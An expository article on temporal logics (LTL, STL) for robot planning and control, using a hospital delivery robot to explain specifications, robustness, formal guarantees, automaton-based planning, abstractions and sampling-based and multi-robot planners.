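# Formal Logic in Robot Control: How Robots Are Held to Written Rules, and Why the Guarantees Are Hard to Scale

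## What a logical rule for a robot is, and what a guarantee says

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does it. Computer scientists developed them for programs and circuits, and engineers now also apply them to robots. They write the robot's required behaviour as a logical formula, called a specification. They then build the robot's controller (the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands) to satisfy the formula, prove that it does, or supervise it so that it does. An ordinary path planner is enough when the robot only has to reach a point without hitting anything. Logic becomes useful when the task also includes an order of visits, a deadline, a safe distance or a duty to react to people. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) starts from these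 demands.

The example throughout is a delivery robot in a hospital building with a charging dock, a corridor, a pharmacy, a ward, a kitchen and a stairwell. Every room opens only onto the corridor. The staff want the robot to visit the pharmacy and the ward again and again, never enter the stairwell, and go to the kitchen whenever someone there calls it.

### From sentences to formulas

The smallest piece of a formula is an atomic proposition, a statement that is either true or false and contains no simpler statement. "The robot is in the ward" is one, written *ward* for short. "The kitchen is calling" is another, written *call*, and its truth depends on the cook and has nothing to do with where the robot is. A labelling function attaches to each state of the robot and its surroundings the set of propositions that are true in it. As the robot drives about, that set changes, and the sequence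 of sets is the word that the robot's trajectory produces. A morning's round might begin like this:

{dock} {corridor} {pharmacy} {corridor} {ward} {corridor} {pharmacy} …

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced as a specification language in 1977, sorts such words into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It takes the familiar connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (implies) and adds operators that refer to later positions in the word:

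- X p, "next p", holds at position i if p holds at position i + 1.
- p U q, "p until q", holds at position i if q holds at some position j ≥ i and p holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.
- F p, "eventually p", holds at position i if p holds at i or at some later position. It abbreviates *true* U p.
- G p, "always p", holds at position i if p holds there and at every later position. It abbreviates ¬F ¬p.

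A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. Words are infinite; for a robot that stops for good, one repeats the last set forever. The staff's wishes now become

G F pharmacy ∧ G F ward ∧ G ¬stairwell ∧ G (call ⇒ F kitchen).

Nested operators are easiest to read from the inside out. F pharmacy holds at any position where the robot is at the pharmacy or will visit it later. G F pharmacy requires this at every position, so there can be no last visit. Suppose the robot leaves the dock and then repeats the loop pharmacy, corridor, ward, corridor forever. Its word satisfies the first three parts of the formula. It also satisfies the fourth as long as nobody calls, since an implication with a false left side is true. A single call from the kitchen would make the fourth part false, because the loop never passes through the kitchen.

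Small changes in the order of the symbols can change what a rule requires. F G ward requires the robot to settle in the ward eventually and never leave. G ¬stairwell keeps the robot out of the stairwell, whereas ¬G stairwell only requires it to be outside the stairwell at least once. The operator U sets the order of events. For example, ¬ward U pharmacy keeps the robot out of the ward until it has been to the pharmacy, and also requires it to get there eventually.

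The meaning of X depends on how one reads the word off the trajectory. Tumova and colleagues start a new position whenever the set of true propositions changes, but they note that others record the set at fixed intervals. On the first reading, a robot that waits in the pharmacy for five seconds and then drives into the corridor satisfies the rule G (pharmacy ⇒ X corridor), provided no call comes in while it waits, since a call would also start a new position. If the set is recorded every second instead, the same robot violates the rule.

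### Rules with distances and deadlines

LTL has no clock and no ruler. "Reach the ward within 60 seconds and stay 0.5 m from people" needs both, and signal temporal logic (STL) supplies them. Its basic pieces are inequalities μ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the robot's state and μ is some real-valued function of it, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. F[0,60] p means that p holds at some moment in the next 60 seconds, G[0,60] p that it holds throughout them. Let d_ward be the robot's distance from the delivery point in the ward, and count the robot as having arrived when it is within 1 m. Let d_person be its distance from the nearest person. The rule is then

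F[0,60] (1 − d_ward ≥ 0) ∧ G[0,60] (d_person − 0.5 ≥ 0).

Intervals can also be nested. Maler and Ničković, who devised STL, give an example from circuit design in which a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. The same pattern in the hospital example is G (call ⇒ F[0,600] G[0,300] kitchen), which requires the robot to reach the kitchen within ten minutes of a call and then wait there five minutes for the tray.

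Since the pieces of an STL formula are numbers before they are truth values, one can ask by how much a trajectory satisfies the rule. The answer is its robustness. The robustness of an inequality μ(x) ≥ 0 at a given moment is just the value of μ(x). Negation flips the sign. For "and" one takes the smaller of the two values and for "or" the larger; G takes the minimum over its interval and F the maximum. For p U q one looks at each moment at which q might come true, takes the smaller of q's value there and the worst value of p up to then, and keeps the best result. Here is the calculation for a robot that logs its distances every ten seconds:

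| Time (s) | d_ward (m) | 1 − d_ward | d_person (m) | d_person − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | −23 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 20 | −19 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 15 | −14 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 11 | −10 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 6 | −5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 2 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The "eventually" part has robustness 0.6 m, the largest number in the third column, and the "always" part has robustness 0.2 m, the smallest number in the last column. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two, so the run satisfies the rule with robustness 0.2 m. If the person at 30 seconds had stood 0.4 m away, the robustness would have been −0.1 m, meaning the run violated the rule by 10 cm.

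Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, state the two theorems that make this number useful. The first is that a signal satisfies the formula if its value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. The second is that if the value is positive, every other signal that stays closer to the recorded one than that value, at all times, also satisfies the formula. So every entry in the robot's log could be wrong by anything less than 20 cm and the verdict on those entries would stand. The idea goes back to Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, who compared two signals that get the same yes-or-no verdict because both obey the same timed rule, although one barely obeys it and a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail.

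When the number is exactly zero, it doesn't show whether the signal satisfies the rule, because the signal is on the boundary. The number can also understate the real margin. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, the rule is to stay in at least one of two overlapping zones, one from −1 to 2 and the other from −2 to 1. A robot at 0 could drift almost 2 units either way and still be in at least one zone, but the calculation gives 1 because it measures the depth in each zone separately and takes the larger.

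The gaps between readings are a more practical problem. Somebody may have brushed past the robot at 35 seconds, and the table would not show it. Fainekos and Pappas add conditions on how fast the signal can change and how often it is sampled. If a robot and a person can close on each other at 2 m/s, a margin of 0.2 m is enough for readings 0.2 seconds apart, because every moment is within 0.1 seconds of a reading. Readings ten seconds apart leave most of the run unchecked.

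The table gives slack in metres, but it can also be measured in seconds. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, define robustness in both space and time. A straight line between the last two readings puts the robot within 1 m of the delivery point after about 56 seconds, so it could have arrived about four seconds later and still met the deadline.

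### What a finite run can refute

Computer scientists call "never enter the stairwell" a safety property (something bad never happens) and "visit the ward again and again" a liveness property (something good eventually happens). A finite record of a robot's movements can show that it broke the first rule, but no finite record can show that it broke the second. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction exact by treating a property as a set of infinite runs. The set is a safety property if every run outside it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in the set.

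If a log shows the robot in the stairwell at 10:42, the robot has broken the rule G ¬stairwell (never enter the stairwell), and nothing it does later can change that. But no finite log can prove that the robot has broken G F ward (keep returning to the ward forever). Even if it has not visited the ward for three weeks, it may still go tomorrow and keep returning, and the infinite run would satisfy the formula. We may know that the battery is dead and the robot will not move again, but that knowledge comes from a model of the battery, not from the log or the formula. A finite log also cannot confirm either rule, since the robot may enter the stairwell next week or stop visiting the ward.

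Many useful rules combine safety and liveness. The rule ¬ward U pharmacy has a safety part (no ward before the pharmacy) and a liveness part (the pharmacy at some point). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The two kinds are proved differently. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves and that excludes the bad event. To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity that must keep falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of doors between the robot and the ward.

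Adding a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule. "Reach the ward" is a liveness rule, but "reach the ward within 60 seconds" is a safety rule, because a robot that misses the deadline has broken the rule and can't undo that later. More generally, if all the time intervals in an STL rule are bounded, a complete recording of finite length is enough to tell whether the robot followed it.

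A robot can obey some prohibitions by doing nothing. If it never leaves its dock, it will never enter the stairwell. The newsletter Computer Things says that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, but this is too strong. The parked robot misses its deadline at the ward, and it may break the half-metre rule if a nurse walks up to it.

### Two models of the same robot

A guarantee about future runs requires a model that generates them. For LTL this is usually a transition system: a finite set of states, a set of actions, a transition relation that lists which states each action can lead to, an initial state, and the labelling function. The delivery robot needs six states, one for each place, with transitions between the corridor and each of the other five. If the kitchen door is sometimes locked, "enter the kitchen" can lead either to the kitchen or back to the corridor.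 The system is then nondeterministic, and a guarantee has to cover both outcomes. A transition system satisfies an LTL formula if every word it can produce satisfies the formula. Algorithms can decide this, usually using an automaton, a machine that reads the word and tracks what remains of the formula to be fulfilled.

Such models grow quickly as they track more facts. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, model a robot in a building of six regions that also receives a parking signal, which doubles the number of states from six to twelve. Each further independent yes-or-no fact, such as whether a door is open, a call has come in, the tray is full or the battery is low, doubles the number again. With ten such facts, including the parking signal, the model has 6,144 states.

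The other kind of model describes the motion itself, by a differential equation with a control input:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the robot's state, ẋ is its rate of change, f is how the state would change with no input, and u is what the controller commands. For a simple wheeled robot, x consists of two coordinates and a heading θ, and u consists of a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. The coordinates then change at the rates v cos θ and v sin θ, the heading changes at the rate ω, and f is zero. The equation includes facts that the six-state map leaves out, such as that the robot cannot slide sideways through a door. STL fits this kind of model naturally, and so do barrier functions, which limit how fast the robot may approach the edge of a safe region. But verification and synthesis become harder. Tumova and colleagues note that both are generally decidable for LTL, which is usually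 paired with discrete graphs, and generally undecidable for STL over continuous signals. Many methods therefore use both models and treat the finite map as an abstraction of the motion, which requires showing that the robot can carry out each transition on the map.

### What a guarantee promises

With a formula φ, a model and some assumptions about the surroundings, one can state what a formal guarantee amounts to:

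*If the model describes the robot accurately, and the surroundings behave as the assumptions allow, then every run of the robot under this controller satisfies φ.*

The guarantee differs from testing because it covers every run the model can generate, however rare, whereas a test of a thousand deliveries covers only those thousand. If the model contains random noise, the guarantee usually weakens to a claim about the probability of satisfying φ. The guarantee still depends on the two conditions and on φ being the right formula.

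Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system". They describe an autonomous vehicle made of simple parts. A planner drew the path, a safety system braked hard if the vehicle strayed from the path and came near an obstacle, and a steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. In a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering could not keep up with the path, so the vehicle drifted towards the barrier and the safety system braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. They traced the fault to an unlucky choice of parameters and found nothing inherently wrong with the software's design. A correct proof about the planner alone, using a model in which the vehicle follows every path exactly, would not have revealed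 the fault.

Assumptions about the surroundings form the left side of an implication in the formula. In the building with the parking signal, the robot must visit one region infinitely often and head for another whenever the signal comes on, assuming the signal is off infinitely often. If someone leaves it on forever, the whole formula is true whatever the robot does. The delivery robot's half-metre rule needs a similar assumption, for example that nobody steps within half a metre of a robot that has stopped. If a visitor leans over the tray, the assumption is broken and the guarantee no longer applies from then on. *A Science of CPS Robustness* treats this as a defect of the usual logic and proposes a variant of LTL with five truth values, in which a small breach of the assumption should cause at most a small breach of the guarantee.

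Choosing how much to assume is also hard. Tumova and colleagues point out that for underwater robots in a current, a cautious estimate of the disturbance can leave no feasible plan, while an estimate that is too low can lead to catastrophic failure.

Finally, the formula may not express what the staff meant. A robot that keeps doubling the time between its visits to the ward, from one hour to two, then four, and so on, still satisfies G F ward. A robot that answers ten calls from the kitchen with a single visit satisfies G (call ⇒ F kitchen). A proof can't uncover such mistakes because it only checks the robot against the formula. The same problem arises when software translates a rule from ordinary language into logic. Writing the rules formally does help designers notice conflicting requirements, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues count this as a use of formal methods in its own right, even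 when nobody proves anything.

### Building, proving and supervising

Engineers can use a formula at different stages of a robot's life. Synthesis takes the model and the formula and computes a controller that satisfies the formula by construction, or shows that none exists. If a synthesis program finds no controller, the rule may be unrealizable, meaning that no controller can satisfy it against everything the surroundings are allowed to do. Alternatively, the model or the assumptions may be too pessimistic, or the method may be incomplete, meaning that it can miss a controller that exists.

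Verification checks an existing controller. It produces either a proof that every run satisfies the formula or a counterexample, a run that violates it, which shows the engineer where to look. This suits a hospital that has bought its robot and does not want to replace the software. But the proof has to cover every run of the model, which can be infeasible for large models.

Monitoring at run time requires much less, because a monitor evaluates the formula only on the run that is taking place. Donzé and colleagues stress that it needs no model of the system, only a signal to observe, so it also works on a robot whose program is secret or too complicated to analyse. Their algorithm computes robustness in time proportional to the length of the recording, which makes it fast enough for routine use. It follows from Alpern and Schneider's definitions that a monitor can catch violations only of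 safety properties, and it catches them when they occur. If it reports that the robot is 0.49 m from a patient, the robot has already broken the rule. To intervene before a violation, a supervisor must predict how far the robot will roll while it brakes, which requires a model.

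## Planning over maps of regions and sampled graphs, 1995 to 2026

Planning is synthesis in its simplest setting, where only the robot moves and the computer has to find one route whose word satisfies the formula. The technique came from program verification. After Pnueli proposed LTL, computer scientists developed model checking, which Wolff (2014), in *Control of Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, describes as an efficient exploration of a system's entire state space to determine whether any behaviour can violate the specification. If the model checker finds such a behaviour, it returns it as a counterexample. The same software can plan for a robot if it is given a map of the building and used to check the claim that no route satisfies the staff's wishes. A counterexample is then a route that does satisfy them.

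Marco Antoniotti and Bud Mishra applied temporal logic to robots as early as 1995, combining it with discrete-event models (states and the events that change them) to synthesise locomotion controllers. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) covered every step from formula to motion. They divide the environment into regions, use a model checker to find a sequence of regions that satisfies the formula, and turn the sequence into continuous trajectories. A critical part of their method is the guarantee that the continuous motion satisfies the same formula as the discrete plan. From 2006 Marius Kloetzer and Calin Belta developed similar methods for robots with linear dynamics.

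### Four steps on the hospital map

The first step is to divide the robot's surroundings into regions so that each proposition is either true throughout a region or false throughout it. The hospital's six places already meet this condition. On an open floor plan, software can draw the boundaries, for example by cutting the free space into triangles.

The second step is to translate the formula into a Büchi automaton. This has a finite set of states, one initial and some accepting, and a transition relation that lists the possible next states for each state and each set of true propositions. The automaton accepts an infinite word if at least one run over the word passes through accepting states infinitely often. An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects according to the state in which it stops, but an infinite word has no end, so it needs a different criterion. Software can translate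 any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the words satisfying it. A model checker translates the negated formula because it searches for violations, while a planner can use the formula itself.

Without the kitchen's calls, the staff's wishes are G F pharmacy ∧ G F ward ∧ G ¬stairwell, and three automaton states are enough:

| State | What the robot still owes | After pharmacy | After ward | After dock, corridor or kitchen | After stairwell |
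|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | the pharmacy, then the ward | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | the ward | 2 | 3 | 2 | none |
| 3 (accepting) | nothing; a new round begins | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |

The automaton has no next state for the stairwell, so a run that gets there ends and the automaton rejects the word. A run reaches state 3 infinitely often only if the robot keeps visiting both rooms.

The third step is to combine the map and the automaton into a product automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a place s and an automaton state q, so there are at most 6 × 3 = 18. The product has a transition from (s, q) to (s′, q′) if the robot can drive from s to s′ and the automaton can move from q to q′ on the propositions that are true in s. A pair is accepting if its automaton state is accepting.

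The robot starts at (dock, 1) and can only drive to (corridor, 1). From there it can enter any of the five rooms, still in state 1. The pair (stairwell, 1) is a dead end. The ward, the kitchen and the dock lead back to (corridor, 1), but the pharmacy leads to (corridor, 2). From (corridor, 2) the robot can again enter any room, and the ward now leads to (corridor, 3). Only 13 of the 18 pairs are reachable, and two of those are stairwell pairs.

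The fourth step is to search this graph for a lasso, a path that leads to an accepting pair and then a cycle that returns to it. Here the path is

(dock, 1) → (corridor, 1) → (pharmacy, 1) → (corridor, 2) → (ward, 2) → (corridor, 3)

and the cycle is

(corridor, 3) → (pharmacy, 1) → (corridor, 2) → (ward, 2) → (corridor, 3).

Dropping the automaton states gives the robot's route. The robot leaves the dock, then alternates between the pharmacy and the ward forever, passing through the corridor each time. Tumova and colleagues note that if the product has any accepting run, it also has one shaped like a lasso. A finite search can therefore determine whether an accepting infinite run exists, and the method is sound and complete on a given map. If the pharmacy door is permanently locked, the automaton never leaves state 1, and the failed search proves that no route on this map satisfies the formula.

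A robot following a lasso repeats the same loop, so it cannot keep doubling the time between its visits to the ward. Engineers can also attach a travel cost to every transition. Tumova and colleagues describe a method that minimises the worst-case cost between successive returns to a chosen place, such as the robot's base.

The size of the automaton can become a problem before the size of the building does. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although Tumova and colleagues add that it is usually much smaller in practice. It does grow exponentially when the task is to visit each of a set of rooms at least once, in any order, because it must distinguish every combination of rooms that the robot has already visited. For ten rooms, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

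The example leaves out the kitchen's calls because the robot does not decide when they come. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) point out in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that a fixed sequence of commands is enough for a deterministic model like this one. If doors may jam or cooks may call at the worst moment, the robot needs a strategy that depends on what it observes, and the search for a path becomes a game against its surroundings. The fixed route also assumes that the robot always knows which place it is in, which is hard to ensure with noisy sensors.

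### When the robot can follow the map

A route on the map is useful only if the robot can drive it. Every transition needs a feedback controller, a rule that computes motor commands from the robot's current position and brings it from one region into the next without entering a third. The complete controller is hybrid because it runs one continuous controller within a region and switches to another at the boundary. In *Mission Accomplished*, Lin (2014) states that the guarantee holds only if these low-level controllers exist, and calls building a suitable abstraction the most difficult part of the procedure.

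Two relations between transition systems make "suitable" precise. A simulation relation from system A to system B pairs states of A with states of B so that

- paired states have the same propositions,
- every initial state of A has an initial partner in B, and
- whenever A can move from a paired state, B can move from the partner to a state that is paired with A's new one.

If such a relation exists, B can produce every word that A can. When A is the map and B is the moving robot, this means that the robot can drive every route on the map, so a plan found on the map is correct. A simulation in the opposite direction means that the map includes everything the robot can do, so if the map has no satisfying route, the robot has none either. A bisimulation is a single relation that works in both directions, and it makes the map equivalent to the robot for any LTL formula over the same propositions.

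Suppose the delivery robot cannot reverse and needs room to turn round. The kitchen has that room just inside the door, but further in it narrows to an aisle between the counters. The six-place map has a transition from the kitchen to the corridor, but a robot in the aisle cannot make it. Splitting the kitchen into "front" and "aisle" fixes the map. In general, one keeps splitting regions until all positions within a region have the same options, and the resulting regions are the states of what Lin calls the quotient system. For most robots, this splitting may never end. Researchers know of exactly bisimilar finite maps only for very simple robots, whose dynamics are essentially linear. For nonlinear robots, they often use an approximate bisimulation instead, in which paired states only have to stay close, and the planner has to leave a corresponding margin around walls and forbidden regions.

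Another option is a conservative abstraction. For every region and command, the software computes all the regions where the robot might end up, including some that it cannot reach but the software cannot rule out. A controller that copes with all of these transitions also works on the robot, but the surplus ones can make a feasible task look impossible. Li's *Robustly Complete Temporal Logic Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems* largely solves this problem with a property called robust completeness. A robustly complete method finds a correct controller whenever the specification would still be realizable with some additional disturbance. For example, the method finds a way through a doorway if the robot could still get through with an extra millimetre of error in its motion, but it may fail if the robot can pass only with no extra error.

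Li's method uses interval arithmetic to work backwards from the goal, collecting the states from which the robot is sure to reach it. A robot that is between 2.0 and 2.5 m along the corridor and drives at 0.9 to 1.1 m/s will be between 2.9 and 3.6 m along it a second later. If that interval lies partly inside and partly outside the target, the software splits the starting region and tests each part. The cells therefore become small only where the motion and the specification require it. Li applied the method to voltage converters, parallel parking and locomotion planning.

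### How grids outgrow computers

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and adaptive splitting only postpones this problem. With ten cells per dimension, a robot on a flat floor with two coordinates and a heading needs 10³ = 1,000 cells. An arm with seven joints needs 10¹⁴, because each joint has an angle and a velocity. Storing that list at one byte per cell would take 100 terabytes, and halving the width of the cells would multiply their number by 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Taking the product with the automaton multiplies the total again.

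In 2014, Wolff wrote that a typical discrete abstraction could handle fewer than six continuous dimensions, whereas quadrotors and simple aircraft models need more than ten. His method avoids the grid but keeps the automaton, which breaks the task into legs of the form "get from this set of states to that one and stay within these limits on the way". Standard motion-planning tools then solve the legs one at a time, so the result depends on how reliably they solve each one. Wolff used this method to plan for a quadrotor and a nonlinear car. Optimisation methods instead reduce the number of cells by covering the free space with a few large convex regions and planning over a graph of them.

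### Finite tasks and a map that learns from failed attempts

In *Sampling-based Motion Planning with Temporal Goals* (2010), Bhatia, Kavraki and Vardi planned for robots with nonlinear second-order dynamics by giving up part of LTL and the requirement that the map be bisimilar to the robot.

Bhatia and colleagues keep only co-safe LTL formulas. A formula is co-safe if every word that satisfies it has a finite beginning, called a good prefix, after which no continuation can make the formula false. An example is F (pharmacy ∧ F ward), "go to the pharmacy and later to the ward". Once the robot has made both visits in that order, the task is complete whatever happens next. An ordinary finite automaton can recognise good prefixes, so the planner needs a finite path and no cycle. To stay within this class, Bhatia and colleagues allow only the temporal operators X, F and U, with negation only directly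 in front of propositions. Without G, the staff can no longer ask for endless rounds or ban the stairwell forever, but they can still ban it until the delivery is complete, with ¬stairwell U ward.

A robot that cannot complete such a task may still complete part of it. The Kavraki Lab lists a framework whose trajectories never violate the safety constraints but may only partially satisfy the co-safe requirement. Its case studies use a car-like robot in an office.

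The planner of Bhatia and colleagues has two layers. The upper one cuts the workspace into triangles that respect both the obstacles and the propositions, and connects neighbouring triangles without checking whether the robot can actually drive between them. It then searches the product of this map and the automaton for a promising sequence. The lower layer tries to follow that sequence by growing a tree of trajectories, each of which it computes from the robot's equations of motion. Its successes and failures flow back into the upper layer through a score for each pair of an automaton state z and a region d:

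w(z, d) = (coverage + 1) · size of d / (distance of z from acceptance · (selections + 1)²).

Coverage is an estimate of how much of the region the tree has filled, distance is the number of automaton steps, and selections is the number of times the planner has already chosen this pair. If the lower layer has tried a doorway four times and covered nothing new, the doorway's score falls to 1/25 of its original value. The upper layer gives a step between two pairs a penalty of 1/(w₁ · w₂), so each step into or out of the doorway now has 25 times its original penalty, and the next plan will probably go elsewhere. Because the scores are only estimates, the planner also occasionally picks a random route.

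The method therefore does not need a bisimilar map. A transition in the map that the robot cannot make lengthens the search, but it cannot produce a false trajectory, because the lower layer only returns motions that it has computed from the equations. Bhatia and colleagues found that two-way exchange was necessary, and that designs with a one-way link, such as a separate monitor for the specification, scaled poorly as the formulas grew. They also found that planning was significantly faster when the regions followed the geometry of obstacles and propositions. A companion paper, *Motion Planning with Hybrid Dynamics and Temporal Goals*, extended the approach to robots with discrete constraints on their dynamics.

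Two details of the method limit its guarantee. The planner checks propositions only at sampling instants, so the robot could cut a corner of the stairwell between two checks. It also evaluates propositions as if the robot were a point, although the collision checker uses the robot's full shape. If the staff forbid the stairwell with a proposition but don't also enter it as an obstacle, the planner may accept as correct a trajectory that puts a front wheel over the top step.

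### Graphs that grow during the search

A planner can also work without fixed regions. A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), a standard tool of motion planning, starts with the robot's present state as its only node. The planner repeatedly draws a random state, finds the nearest node in the tree, steers from there towards the random state for a short time and adds the state it reaches to the tree. This can work in high-dimensional spaces where a grid would not fit into memory, because the planner stores only the states it has visited.

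To follow a formula, the tree must also record the automaton's state. In *Sampling-based path planning under temporal logic constraints with real-time adaptation* (2023), each node is a pair of a robot state and an automaton state. After each steering step, the planner pairs the new robot state with the possible automaton states. It adds the pairs it can connect to the tree and sets the others aside, since later samples may connect them. The robot starts moving as soon as the planner finds a feasible plan.

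Such a tree is enough for a finite task, but a task that repeats forever needs a cycle, which a tree does not have. In *Sampling-based Motion Planning with Deterministic µ-Calculus Specifications*, Karaman and Frazzoli (2009) use the µ-calculus, a logic that defines repetition through fixed points, and check a growing graph for a suitable cycle. Vasile and Belta (2013), in *Sampling-Based Temporal Logic Path Planning*, do the same for LTL, whose formulas are much easier to write and read. They keep the graph sparse, and the work of looking for a satisfying path at each iteration depends only on the number of new samples, so the planner does not repeat the whole search whenever the graph grows. In *Reactive Sampling-Based Temporal Logic Path Planning*, they compute such a graph in advance for the long-term mission and add a second sampling planner that runs while the robot drives and serves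 requests the robot senses nearby.

None of these planners can prove that a task is impossible, as the search on the hospital map did when the pharmacy was locked. Vasile and Belta prove that their method is probabilistically complete, which means that if a satisfying path exists, the probability that the planner has found one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. Suppose the only route leads through a narrow doorway, and each sample has a one in a thousand chance of landing where the planner needs it. The planner still has a 37% chance of having missed the doorway after 1,000 samples, and a 0.7% chance after 5,000. If there is no doorway, it keeps sampling forever. Someone who stops it after an hour cannot tell whether the task is impossible or the planner needed more samples, because the chance per sample is unknown in practice.

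Many planners are also asymptotically optimal, meaning that the cost of their best path approaches the lowest possible cost, again as the number of samples goes to infinity. They achieve this by reconnecting nodes whenever they find a lower-cost way to reach them. RRT\* is the variant of RRT that does this.

Manipulation is harder for these methods than driving because the state must include every object's position as well as the arm's fourteen dimensions. Five different objects can be arranged on ten shelf spaces in 30,240 ways, and in another 25,200 ways when one of them is in the gripper. He, Lahijanian, Kavraki and Vardi addressed planning for such tasks in 2015, in *Towards Manipulation Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications*.

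### Teams of robots

Planning for a team combines the robots' maps into a product that grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots in the six-place hospital have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, joint positions, and the three-state automaton triples that. STyLuS\* (Kantaros and Zavlanos, 2018) avoids building this whole product. It takes one formula for the whole team and grows a tree inside the product automaton, computing states only as it samples them. It first deletes automaton transitions that can never occur, such as one that requires a robot to be in two separate rooms at once. When sampling, it is more likely to extend tree nodes whose automaton state is closest to acceptance, and to choose moves along the shortest path to the places that trigger the next automaton transition.

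Kantaros and Zavlanos compared the time to a first plan with two general-purpose model checkers, NuSMV and nuXmv, on a task with a 21-state automaton. They ran their own algorithm in MATLAB on a computer with 4 GB of memory:

| Robots | Places per robot | Product states | STyLuS\* | NuSMV / nuXmv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 10¹⁰ | 1.1 s | under 1 s |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10³¹ | 3.8 s | about 50 s / 40 s |
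| 10 | 2,500 | 10³⁵ | 12 s | failed / about 31 min |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰ | 37 s | both failed |
| 200 | 10,000 | 10⁸⁰⁰ | 35 min | both failed |

For the 200 robots, the algorithm found its plan with trees of 728 nodes in total. A search this small can succeed in a space as large as 10⁸⁰⁰ because the plans that satisfy the formula aren't necessarily rare. If a formula only constrains where certain robots must be at certain stages, the others can be almost anywhere, and an enormous number of plans satisfy it.

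The test maps also favoured STyLuS\*. Kantaros and Zavlanos generated nearly all of them at random, with an average of 42 neighbours per place in the largest, and let every robot wait at any place. When they removed the option to wait from a problem with ten robots and 10²¹ states, STyLuS\*'s time rose from 1.1 to 17.7 seconds, while the model checkers needed about 3. With a 59-state automaton, the nine-robot problem took STyLuS\* 40 seconds and the model checkers less than one. STyLuS\* has a clear advantage for large teams on dense maps, but not on some small problems.

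Most of the gain comes from the bias in sampling. On the nine-robot problem, the planner reached its first accepting state in 0.42 seconds with biased sampling and 1.34 hours with uniform sampling. After five and a half hours, the best path it had found for the part of the plan before the cycle was 315 m long with bias and 706 m without it. Because nobody knows in advance whether the favoured states lead to a workable plan, Kantaros and Zavlanos advise against making the bias too strong.

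They prove that the algorithm is probabilistically complete and give a convergence rate, which was new for planners of this kind. For a satisfying path with K states, μ is the sum, over all iterations so far, of the probability that the iteration adds the path's next missing state to the tree. Once μ exceeds K, the chance that the planner has reached the path's end is at least 1 − e^(K − μ/2). For a path of six states and a probability of 0.1 per iteration, this bound reaches 99% after about 212 iterations. With a probability of 0.01, it takes about 2,120. The formula describes how fast the search converges, but a user can't use it to decide when to give up, because the probabilities depend on a path the planner hasn't found yet.

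The times in the table are for a first plan only. To get these times, Kantaros and Zavlanos switched off the reconnection step that the proof of optimality depends on. They left it on for a problem with two robots and 6,144 product states. There, STyLuS\* found the optimal first leg of 5 m, compared with 8.9 m for the model checkers' plan.

The algorithm also assumes that each robot already has a discrete map and a controller for each transition in it, so the problem of grids growing with dimension remains unsolved. The product assumes that all the robots move in step. If one transition takes five seconds and another a minute, the fast robot has to wait. The planner can keep robots a minimum distance apart by rejecting samples that put them too close together, but its running time then rises with the required distance.

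### Cars and deadlines

Recent work on single robots has concentrated on kinodynamic constraints, the limits that speed, acceleration and steering place on a path. Tumova and colleagues (2026) call them a major reason that sampling-based planning with temporal logic takes so much computation. The difficulty is in the steering step, where RRT\* has to connect two given states exactly. For a car, this means solving an equation for the steering commands that lead from one position and heading to another, which is impractical to do thousands of times.

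Chatrola, Leahy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Motion Planning with Kinodynamic and Spatio-Temporal Constraints*, build on a planner that needs no such connections. That planner applies a random command for a random time and keeps the state the car reaches. Random commands alone rarely take the car through several regions on schedule, so the researchers add guidance in three stages. The software first lists every order of visiting the regions that doesn't contradict the deadlines. For one order at a time, it then draws a path through the regions that ignores the car's dynamics. Finally, it grows a tree of trajectories the car can follow within a set distance of this path, using STL robustness as the cost, and stops as soon as the robustness is no longer negative.

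The guiding path consists of numbered layers, one for each region and one for each stretch between regions. The planner keeps a new state only if its layer is the same as its parent's or adjacent to it. This lets the car cross its own track, because the layer numbers prevent the planner from joining two states that lie at the same spot on the floor but belong to different stages of the journey.

Chatrola and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car model, comparing it with the same base planner using the STL cost but no guidance. They ran each planner 60 times across three environments. Both planners solved the first task, which had two regions and no deadlines. The second task had four timed goals, and the car had to reach the first within 3 seconds. The unguided planner took a long way round an obstacle and missed some deadlines, while the guided planner met the deadlines with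 a tenth as many states in its graph. In the third task, overlapping time windows allowed six orders, and the guided planner was still faster even though it had to run once for each order.

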